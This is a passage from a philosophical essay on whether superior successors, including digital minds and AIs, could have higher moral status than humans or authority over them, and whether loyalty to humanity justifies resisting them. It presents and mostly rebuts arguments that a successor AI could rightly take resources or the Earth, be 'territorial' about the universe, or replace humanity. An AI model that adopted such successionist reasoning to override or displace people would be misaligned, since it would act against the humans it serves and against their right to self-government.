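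Smith's examples can also support a different prediction from Agar's. In each, people who had thought of themselves as a higher sort of human came to accept others as equals. Concern for animals has grown in a similar way. If enhanced beings have gone further in the same direction, they may be less inclined than humans to rank others below themselves. This prediction only extrapolates from a few centuries of human history, but it is no weaker than Agar's, and it doesn't depend on minds that nobody has met.

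### Whether to create them

Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons, even though he assumes that they would treat humans exactly as humans deserved. He worries that humans would deserve less once post-persons existed.

Agar starts from McMahan's suggestion that persons are inviolable to a very high degree, but not absolutely. It might be right, for example, to kill a few workers at a nuclear plant if nothing else would stop the reactor from destroying a town. In such *supreme emergencies*, sacrificing post-persons would be harder to justify than sacrificing humans. Agar is more worried about *supreme opportunities*, in which sacrificing someone would produce a large benefit. People don't allow researchers to kill one human to find a cure for others, but they do allow lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys for human benefit. Post-persons might have their own diseases, and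 humans might be ideal subjects for research into those diseases. Any cure would go to post-persons first, just as treatments for Parkinson's disease now go to human patients before monkeys.

Whether post-persons could justifiably experiment on humans depends on why humans are protected from such experiments now. One explanation is that humans can reason about what to do, which they could still do after post-persons arrived. Another is that humans have the highest moral status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true. Agar prefers the second explanation because people already use living things of lower status to benefit those of higher status, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys to help humans. But the first explains these practices too, since carrots can't feel and monkeys apparently can't reason as persons do. The second also has the strange implication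 that a human patient could become an acceptable subject for lethal research because a being of higher status had landed on the planet, though nothing about the patient had changed.

If Agar is right, the higher moral status of successors is a reason not to create them. He describes post-persons as especially "morally needy", and points out that nobody has a duty to create them. Similarly, a family has no duty to buy a horse it can't afford to feed, though it would have to feed one if it bought it. His argument applies to enhanced humans and artificial minds, but not to aliens, who would exist and have needs without our creating them.

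Wasserman questions this step too, and doubts that the burden of meeting post-persons' needs would make it wrong to create them. Some parents knowingly have children whose needs will take over their lives, and most people don't condemn them. But those parents bear most of the burden themselves, whereas the makers of post-persons would impose it on everyone.

Douglas had already argued against Buchanan in a 2011 article. Buchanan doubted both that enhancement could create beings of higher status and that such beings would leave ordinary humans worse protected. Douglas thought both doubts failed, partly because a weak threshold explains human equality as well as a strong one does. He argued instead that even if humans lost some immunity to harm, the distribution of immunity across all beings need not become worse.

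Douglas (2012), replying to Agar in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but makes three objections to the case against creating them. The first is that Agar uses what has happened to monkeys to infer that humans would be worse off, but people often mistreat monkeys, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. Douglas argues that the right comparison is with a world in which humans used animals only in justified ways, perhaps compensating them for any harm. Animals might not be worse off in that world than in one without humans.

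Second, even an uncompensated harm could be worth it. Douglas imagines a world with all the animals of this one but no persons, and an observer who can bring persons into existence. The persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of these persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't obvious that the observer ought to refuse. Third, if existing people could become post-persons without ceasing to be themselves, they would benefit from the extra protection.

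The second point matters most for a successionist, because it depends on the value of the successors' lives. But Douglas's observer is neither a person nor one of the animals, and loses nothing either way. Humans who decided to create post-persons would be risking themselves, their children and many people who had never agreed to it. Douglas's case shows that harm to the existing inhabitants doesn't automatically settle the matter, but it leaves open whether they may give their own survival more weight than an outside observer would.

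### One successor against five humans

Suppose that a successor's claims count ten times as much as a human's. The successor and five humans are about to die, and each would lose an equally good and long life. If we simply add up the weighted claims, the right act serves the greater total. A different rule forbids killing a person to benefit others.

| Choice | Simple addition | No killing persons to benefit others |
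|---|---|---|
| Rescue the successor or the five humans, but not both | Rescue the successor (10 against 5) | Allows either |
| Kill the five humans to save the successor | Kill them (10 against 5) | Forbids it |
| Kill the successor to save the five humans | Don't kill it (10 against 5) | Forbids it |
| Kill the successor to save eleven humans | Kill it (11 against 10) | Forbids it |

So even people who accept the tenfold weight can deny that the successor may use humans as spare parts. The rule protects humans completely against that, and it protects the successor too, since the successor is also a person. The rule doesn't cover choices about whom to rescue, where the higher status could matter a great deal.

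Rights that come in degrees give an intermediate answer. If killing a human requires a benefit at least 1,000 times as great as the harm, killing five requires a benefit worth 5,000 human lives. One successor's life is worth 10 human lives, so the killing would be justified only by saving at least 500 successors.

Even if interests are simply added up, a being with higher status doesn't always take priority, because its status multiplies what it has at stake, and that may be small. Suppose the successor is a program that engineers can restore from yesterday's backup. It would lose only one day by "dying", which the tenfold weight makes equivalent to ten human days. If the five humans each have forty years left, they stand to lose about 73,000 days between them, so the rescuers should save the humans.

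The same weight might give the successor a larger share of scarce resources without giving it everything. If a fixed supply of land were divided among the same six beings, and each gained equally from every doubling of its share, the weighted total would be highest when shares were proportional to weights. The successor would get two thirds (10/15) and each human 1/15, compared with a sixth each if they all had equal status. Only something like Nozick's monster, which gains at least as much from each additional acre as from the first, would get all the land.

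All these results depend on the weight being ten, and no theory provides a way to find the right weight. If it were four, simple addition would favor saving the five humans. Anyone who claims that a successor should win such conflicts needs to justify both ranking it higher and how much higher they rank it.

### Digital minds with superhuman claims

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss artificial minds with both kinds of advantage in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021). *Super-beneficiaries* would get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. For example, they might think a thousand times faster, and so get many more years of experience from a year's supply of electricity. *Super-patients* would have a higher moral status than humans. Digital minds could also copy themselves, so even if each had an ordinary claim, their combined claims could be enormous.

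Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring such claims could be a moral catastrophe, while honouring them naively could be a disaster for humanity. They compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and the rest to humans. Total well-being would be almost as high under the third option as under the second. The third could also be very good for humans, because digital minds might make the world so rich that even 0.01% would exceed everything humans have today.

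The bargain would be terrible for humans without that growth. The world now produces somewhat over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and 0.01% of that is little more than a dollar per person. So the bargain's appeal depends on an economic forecast, and on digital minds leaving humans their share once they no longer need to. But a successor's greater claims don't imply that humans should disappear, because it may be possible to satisfy even vastly greater claims almost completely and leave humans plenty.

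Copying also makes it unclear how many claims there are, which is Schwitzgebel's third route. He imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge, wholly or partly. It might deserve the consideration due to one person, a hundred, or some number in between, and there may be no definite answer. People may need different rules for different purposes, perhaps protecting every copy from torture but allocating housing to the group as a whole. Even if the copies' claims added up to a large total, that wouldn't show that any one copy ranked above a human.

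### Counting for more and giving orders

If a successor had a higher moral status than humans, they might owe it priority in a rescue and a larger share of a scarce medicine. They might also need a much stronger reason to harm it than to harm one another. A successionist who argues that humans should obey it would also have to show that its higher status gives it authority over them.

Most people think that humans count for more than dogs or cattle, but they don't think that these animals owe humans service. One could object that animals, unlike humans, can't have duties. But even among humans, having priority doesn't always bring the right to command. The adults on a sinking ship may have a duty to give children the first places in the lifeboats, but they don't have to let the children command the ship. In most homes a newborn's needs come before almost everything its parents want, and the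 parents still make the decisions. These children have priority because of their needs, not a higher status. But status, like need, affects how much weight decision-makers should give someone's interests without determining who makes the decisions.

A successor's greater *abilities* could threaten human self-government in another way. Douglas (2015) notes in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* that adults usually think they may set up political institutions that children and some cognitively disabled adults can't take part in. Beings capable of far more sophisticated cooperation might claim the same right against ordinary humans. Buchanan has a similar worry, which Gray explains by analogy with card games, where bridge players may play without people who know only Go Fish.

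This would be a serious loss, but it could happen even if the successor had no higher status. Children have full moral status but can't vote, so equal status doesn't guarantee a share in power. Buchanan expects enhanced beings to have the same status as everyone else. The analogy also doesn't justify ruling over humans, since wanting a table to themselves gives the bridge players no right to tell the others how to play Go Fish or to take their cards.

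Higher status alone also wouldn't give humans a duty to die out or leave the Earth. If a successor and some humans both needed the last habitable valley to survive, the successor's claim might be stronger, and the humans might have to bear a terrible loss. But that duty would come from an emergency in which there wasn't room for both. Even people who would clear a colony of rats to build a hospital don't usually think they may exterminate the rats on land that nobody needs.

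## Loyalty to humanity and its limits

A successor's demands are easier to refuse if it lacks something, such as goodness or a right to rule. The harder case is a successor that lacks nothing. It is more capable and kinder than humans, judges right and wrong better, has higher moral status, and concludes after long thought that the world would go better without humans. Many people would still want to resist. Similarly, a mother who learned that a kinder and richer couple would raise her son better wouldn't usually think she had to hand him over. She might admit all the couple's advantages and still think she could keep him because he is her son.

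### Mattering to the universe and mattering to us

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this attitude towards humanity in *The Human Prejudice*, a 2002 lecture published in 2006, after his death. He begins with the old belief that humans have a definite importance in the universe. Some Renaissance writers thought humans were the finest things in creation and Luther thought they were wretched sinners, but both assumed that God took a close interest in them. Others look at the size of the universe and conclude that humans hardly matter.

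Williams thinks this gloomy conclusion repeats the mistake by assuming that there is a cosmic test of significance, which humans fail. In his view there is no such test, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anyone could apply it. He finds the same confusion in Bertrand Russell's "A Free Man's Worship", and cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey's remark that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

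If there is no cosmic point of view, people who put humans first don't have to claim that humans are more important in an absolute sense. They may mean only that humans are more important *to us*. In Williams's example, people who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building send all the help they can for that reason alone, without asking how clever or self-aware the victims are.

Critics of this preference usually want to replace "human" with a list of qualities such as reason and self-awareness. Williams asks why those qualities should count. If they count because people value them, then being human counts too, because people also value human beings. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the critics are again assuming a cosmic scale of importance. Williams argues that no such scale exists, so a successor would not rank above humans by having far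 more reason.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The College of Charleston's teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raise the question of why critics of the preference would need a cosmic point of view. A woman who thinks a pig's pain is as bad as a child's is making a human judgement, which doesn't require one. Derek Shiller could likewise say that, as a human, he cares more about how well future lives go than about whose lives they are. Williams has removed one objection to loyalty to humanity, but humans can still argue about whether they should be loyal.

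Williams also attacks the imaginary observer many utilitarians use to correct human bias, who takes on all the world's suffering equally. He thinks anyone who did this would live through an unendurable nightmare and would destroy the planet to end it. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who popularised the term "speciesism", replied that a sensible observer would count happiness as well as suffering. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams, answering that the happiness would be little consolation to anyone in such torment. But this answer seems to depend on what human minds can bear. A doctor treating the wounded after an explosion can give each patient's pain equal weight without feeling any of it, and would probably do her job worse if she felt it all.

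### The well-meaning aliens

Robert Nozick argued that if humans may eat less intelligent animals, more intelligent visitors from space may eat humans. Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights if they came to eat humans. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. Williams considers hostile aliens an easy case, and then imagines friendlier ones.

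In one version, the aliens are kind but revolting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live closely with humans. In another, they are moderately good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and far more experienced than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's species or culture leads to conflict, so they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and, as far as necessary, some of what makes human cultures distinctive.

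Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He thinks people already use this ethical concept whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They rarely have to state it because no other animal on Earth can argue with them about it.

The collaborators might appeal to moral principles that any rational being could share. Williams points out that such principles might not determine how two very different species should live together. The best arrangement might be a non-aggression pact, with each keeping its distance. But he concedes that the collaborators could be right if the two species had to live together and the aliens had learned from experience that tolerating human prejudices led to injustice.

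Williams then imagines that the aliens might find that human prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He claims that collaborators who hesitated couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't "just another self-serving prejudice". He doesn't claim that wise aliens would judge humans this way, or that the collaborators would have to agree. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

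Singer answered in 2009, in a passage that Grau quotes and admires for its candour: "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever see no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thought people should reject the tribal instinct to defend their species.

Singer's answer is less decisive than it seems, because the two sides disagree about what is right. Suppose a father can save either his daughter or two strangers from drowning, and saves his daughter. He may think that a father does nothing wrong by saving his own child first, without believing in "my family, right or wrong". Someone who resists a successor could similarly hold that morality lets humans refuse to disappear, even if their disappearance would make the world better.

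"Which side are you on?" isn't an argument either. A soldier in an unjust army might truthfully answer that he is on his country's side, even though he ought to desert. The story of the aliens shows what people may have to accept if they give no weight to being human. Some readers will find that intolerable. Others will accept it, as Singer does, and to persuade them, a defender of humanity would have to explain why loyalty to humanity is better than other loyalties that people now condemn.

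### Whether the same reasoning would excuse racism

If "she is one of us" is a good reason for a human to favour humans, a white man could give the same reason for favouring white people. Singer compares the two attitudes, as Larry Page did when he accused Elon Musk of speciesism. Jeff McMahan makes a similar comparison. He defends moral individualism, the view that how people may treat a being depends on its own characteristics, not on the group it belongs to. Species, like race, is a biological category, and he doubts that membership of either matters much in itself.

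Williams replies that the two attitudes work differently. When racists and sexists had to defend themselves, they seldom relied on "he's black" or "she's a woman" alone. They made false claims about the intelligence or character of black people and women, which served to keep the system going. People who say "it's a human being" usually offer no further reason, and don't seem to need one. He adds that the only question about other animals is how humans should treat them, since animals can't take part in the discussion. A man who thinks about women this way is already prejudiced, because women can take part in it.

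Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, objected in "What Do We Owe the Gods?" (2009) that this difference is an accident of history. A racist could treat whiteness as a basic reason, without any theory about intelligence, and humans could defend their privileges with bad theories, such as that only they have souls. In a later paper with two colleagues, he added that only humans can understand the claim "it's a human being", so they have never had to justify it to anyone it excludes.

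Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, not how they must work. This is a fair reading, but it leaves Williams with no reply to a racist who invents no excuses. Williams's point about animals also won't help against a successor, which could argue back as well as any human and probably better. Williams sees this, and says that if the aliens came, it would be a serious mistake to think that the only question was how humans should treat them.

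In "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978), the American philosopher Cora Diamond notes that humans don't eat their dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the flesh would be safe. People don't arrive at this rule by considering a corpse's interests. Diamond thinks that treating one another as something not to eat is part of what gives people the idea of a human being, along with customs such as naming babies and holding funerals. Someone who begins with a list of mental capacities leaves all this out. She doesn't mean to excuse the neglect of animals, and thinks people can extend to them some of the fellow feeling they have for humans. She later defended Williams's lecture, arguing that Singer and McMahan had misunderstood it.

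McMahan accepts that his view has trouble justifying the difference between how people treat dead humans and dead animals. But in a passage that Grau quotes, he asks whether the customs challenge moral individualism or the other way around. The question is a good one because racist societies had deep customs too. Many towns in the American South had separate cemeteries for black and white people, and some residents no doubt saw this as part of who they were. So the depth of a custom can explain why people find it hard to give up, but it can't show that the custom is just.

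Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on genes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon, and expects they wouldn't much mind. Grau agrees, but thinks this only shows that the biologist's concept of a species is the wrong one. In the everyday sense, silicon neighbours who had grown up, married and mourned alongside everyone else would count as human. This seems right, but it makes loyalty to humanity harder to invoke against a successor, because a concept that includes silicon neighbours might one day include artificial minds that had shared human life for long enough.

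People could instead judge a loyalty by what it leads them to do. A grandmother who teaches her grandchildren Basque and donates to a Basque school wrongs nobody. If she tried to stop her Spanish neighbours from voting, her love of Basque culture would not excuse it. On this view, racism is wrong because it denies people what they are owed, whether or not the racist offers a theory to justify it. A white father who saves his daughter from a river before a black stranger is not being racist, provided he would do the same if the stranger were white.

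This test may also explain why many critically minded people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, a pattern Williams noticed and left aside. Loyalty in a dominant group could be objectionable because it often deprives others of things they are entitled to, while loyalty in a subordinate group often protects what little the group has. Humans are the dominant group when they farm chickens, but they would be the subordinate group under a successor. So someone could, without contradiction, reject favouritism towards humans in farming and support human solidarity against a successor.

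### Humans or persons

Savulescu thinks that people care about persons more than about humans as such. His evidence is that doctors sometimes withdraw feeding tubes from patients with severe brain damage, who are human but have lost the capacities of a person. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) change Williams's example so that the people in the burning building are permanently unconscious. They expect readers to feel much less urgency about sending help.

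The altered example is good evidence that consciousness matters, but it doesn't show that being human adds nothing. Testing that would require comparing two conscious persons, only one of whom was human. Grau doubts that withdrawing a feeding tube proves anyone has stopped valuing the patient. If practices are evidence of what people value, he adds, Savulescu must also count the practices that honour humans who can't think, including the treatment of the dead.

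Williams and Savulescu disagree partly because they have different views about reasons. Williams held that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. Savulescu objects that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care. Grau answers that Williams counted loyalties and emotional habits among people's motives, and thought that deliberation and imagination could change those motives, so many indifferent parents could still have a reason to care. He also points out that even if some reasons apply to people whatever their motives, one of these could be a reason for humans to care about humanity, so the dispute doesn't settle whether humans have such a reason.

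Savulescu says that resisting aliens who want to destroy humanity for the sake of a better world could be rational, because self-interest also gives people reasons to act. He compares this to the case of a soldier who has a duty to die for his country but may have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because the question was whether resistance could be morally justified. Elsewhere in his chapter, Savulescu says that humans might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

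Self-interest also accounts for too few of the people who would resist. A dying woman with no children has little to lose if the aliens arrive next week. If she hides her neighbours' children from them, loyalty explains her action much better than self-interest does, and most people wouldn't say she was abandoning her moral duty.

### What reasonable partiality would permit

Savulescu was more sympathetic to this kind of loyalty in his work with Pugh and Kahane. They ask how far partiality could support objections to radical human enhancement, starting with the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen thought people should be biased towards keeping something valuable even if they could replace it with something more valuable. Someone might leave St Paul's Cathedral as it is even if alterations would make it a better building. A musician might keep the battered instrument she learned on because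 it is hers. Cohen said he wouldn't want to engineer away all of humanity's bad features, partly because they belong to the particular creatures people cherish.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think "because they are us" needs more support as a reason to favour humans, since a racist could say it too. They borrow from the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of patriotism, which holds that reasonable partiality depends on how much good the members of a group have produced together and how far they share a history. On this account, two former SS men have no good reason to favour each other, because their shared history is evil. A husband has no reason to favour an exact copy of his wife over strangers, because he and the copy have no past together.

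Humans share a history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons, and no other animal took part in it. They have also produced science, art and a great deal of welfare. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu add that people may need to belong to a larger human enterprise for their lives to have meaning. They conclude that partiality to humanity can be reasonable, though it is weaker than partiality to friends and family.

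Awkwardly, this account makes loyalty to humanity depend on whether humans have done more good than harm. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think most people believe the good outweighs the harm, but Richard Sutton considers humanity's record poor, and a wise successor might agree. The test may be too strict, since a woman whose relatives have spent three generations quarrelling and going bankrupt may still put her brother before a stranger.

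On this account, someone who can rescue either a human or a kindly extraterrestrial from a fire may choose the human, because the respect due to persons gives her no reason to prefer either. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu cite McMahan's view that partiality to one's species could justify doing at most "marginally more" for its members, without lowering the respect due to anyone else. They go further and hold that humans, if forced to choose, could save humanity over an objectively more valuable alien civilisation, "at least up to a point". They don't say where that point is, and choosing humanity over a thousand such civilisations would be much harder to defend.

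Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu also think that partiality can give humans a reason not to replace themselves with superior post-humans, even if the change would clearly be better from an impartial point of view. They note that Robert Adams made a similar suggestion in 1979. But this reason applies only to sudden and radical change. An old man who has forgotten being six may still be the same person, because he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being six. Humanity could likewise change completely over many generations without a break in its history.

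### A preference for one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, the AI researcher who wrote the forum post about llamas peacefully replacing the chimpanzees who raised them, bases a similar conclusion on a preference for her own kind. She accepts that a theory of value requiring biological humans would be hard to justify, and she doesn't offer one. She would rather have her own family than random strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She objects to successionism because accepting it means denying this preference altogether.

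Panickssery says biology has hardwired the preference in her. One reader replied that biology had also hardwired him to enjoy defeating and hurting people who opposed him, and that he worked hard to suppress it. This is a fair reply because the origin of a desire doesn't justify acting on it. But Panickssery can defend her preference without appealing to biology, just as a father can love his children without citing evolution. Whether he may act on that love depends on what he does to other people.

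Like Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, she accepts gradual change if each generation endorses the next. This condition is hard to apply because people may come to welcome changes they would once have rejected. Another reader wrote that his younger self would have been horrified by the man he became, though he is now glad of the changes. If earlier generations have to approve, much past moral progress would fail the test, since many nineteenth-century parents would have disapproved of their great-grandchildren's views on sex and religion. If only later generations have to approve, a successor that was glad to have replaced humans would pass.

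The LessWrong essay *Alignment and succession* states the attitude more boldly, recommending "a certain territoriality". On this view, people may protect themselves and their share of the universe, and may have goals without justifying them objectively, even if someone has proved that another arrangement would be better. A commenter asked why AIs shouldn't then be territorial about the whole universe and take it, whatever humans thought was best. He added that the founders of AI companies could use the same argument to defend their businesses.

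This is a serious objection if territoriality means only that each side may fight for what it wants. Humans would then have the kind of right Hobbes described, a liberty that puts no duty on anyone else. As with Stirner and his tiger, the successor could attack and humans could resist without either wronging the other, and the successor might win.

The objection is weaker against a rule that everyone may defend what is theirs and nobody may take what belongs to others. Two neighbours can both claim a right to keep burglars out without gaining a right to each other's houses. A successor could use the rule to justify resisting humans who wanted to delete it for no good reason, but not to justify clearing humanity off the Earth. Williams's non-aggression pact would be an agreement of this kind.

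A rule against taking what belongs to others favours whoever arrived first. Humans already claim nearly all land, so a new mind would begin with no property to defend. If it had needs, humans would probably owe it some share, as they would owe food and shelter to a child born into a world where adults had already claimed everything. The rule also wouldn't stop a successor from gradually buying the Earth from willing sellers. Humans who wanted to prevent that couldn't rely on a right of self-defence and would need laws limiting how much anyone could own.

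### When resisters seek power

Resisting a very powerful being takes a great deal of power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the danger of seeking such power in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (AGI is AI that can match humans at almost any intellectual task). Some people distrust both nature and mere intelligence, and therefore want human values to control the future. Carlsmith shares many of their fears, but he notes how easily their distrust can turn into a wish to control everything.

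One of Carlsmith's examples is Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander argues that competition rewards people who sacrifice good things for power, until nothing good is left. To prevent this, he wants to put a "Gardener" over the entire universe to look after human values. Carlsmith points out that Alexander knew the danger, since he wrote that giving one person complete control risks producing a Stalin.

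Carlsmith also discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that someone may have to use AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that kills humanity. To convey how much power this would take, Yudkowsky gave the example of burning all the GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, though he said he didn't recommend it. Carlsmith asks what else people with that much power could do.

If every intelligent agent seeks power for its own ends, as this picture assumes, it is odd to condemn an AI for being grabby, because its human opponents want the same resources and differ only in what they would do with them. Carlsmith warns that "you can end up lobbing insults at the AI that apply to yourself". He accepts that people need power for some purposes, such as curing diseases and defeating the Nazis. He also distinguishes someone who would accept power if it came without ethical problems from someone trying to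 become a dictator. But he thinks the history of tyranny gives people good reason to value checks and balances and individual rights, and that they may forget this if they think only about whose values will win.

The history of Athens fits his warning well, because an alliance formed to resist a greater power became a threat to smaller cities. After the Greeks drove out Xerxes, Athens led an alliance of cities to continue the war against Persia. Within about a decade it was using force against allies that tried to leave, and in 454 BC it moved the common treasury to Athens. Less than forty years later it destroyed Melos.

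Loyalty to humanity does not support such a seizure of power. Humanity can't hold power as a single body, so some government, company or group would hold it, and would probably claim to act for the species. But loyalty to humanity is loyalty to all humans, including the billions whom that group would rule without asking. If it is a reason to prevent a successor from ruling humans without their consent, it is also a reason to prevent a few humans from doing so. People resisting a successor could reduce this danger by setting limits on their emergency powers in advance and letting others enforce them.

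### What partiality could justify

"Resistance" covers very different acts. Humans might defend themselves from a successor, refuse to serve it, refuse to create it, or mistreat it.

Refusing to serve needs the least justification. If a stranger tells a woman to carry his bags, she can refuse without appealing to loyalty. Greater ability, wisdom or moral status wouldn't give a successor authority over humans, so they could refuse its orders without being partial to their own kind. They might still have to cooperate when other lives depended on it, as in a quarantine. Loyalty to humanity would then be a reason to comply, because the people at risk would be human.

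Self-defence usually doesn't need partiality either, since people may fight off an attacker who has no right to harm them. Partiality matters when the attackers may be justified, as Williams's last aliens may be. In a similar case that philosophers discuss, a pilot fighting for a just cause is about to bomb a weapons factory, and the explosion will kill some innocent villagers nearby. Many people think the villagers may shoot down the plane to save themselves, even if the pilot is right to attack. Partiality could allow a man from the next village, who is in no danger, to help them because they are his friends. It could likewise allow humans to defend one another against a successor that had good impartial reasons to remove them, though only with as much force as they needed. If the successor offered to settle on an empty planet instead, killing it would no longer be self-defence.

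Partiality is strongest as a reason for refusing to create a successor. As Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu argue, a being suffers no harm if nobody creates it, so humans who declined to make a superior species wouldn't be putting their interests ahead of anyone's. A couple may likewise decide not to have a child, even if they are sure the child would be happier than they are. Shiller's principle wouldn't require humans to create a successor either, if giving up their own future would be a great sacrifice. But refusing could harm humans who are already alive, such as patients the successor would have cured, and someone loyal to humanity has to count them too. This reason also doesn't apply to aliens or to a successor that already exists.

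Partiality can't justify mistreatment. A mother may spend her savings on her own son's education instead of a stranger's, but she may not poison his rival before an exam. If a successor could suffer, loyalty to humanity wouldn't justify torturing it or forcing it to work for humans, just as it doesn't justify doing the same to extraterrestrials or other people. The hardest case is a peaceful successor that might become dangerous later. Humans could reasonably keep it away from weapons and power stations while they learned more about it, as countries do with neighbours they don't yet trust. Destroying it merely because it might one day outcompete them would be much harder to defend, and many people would rightly call it murder to kill a human for that reason.
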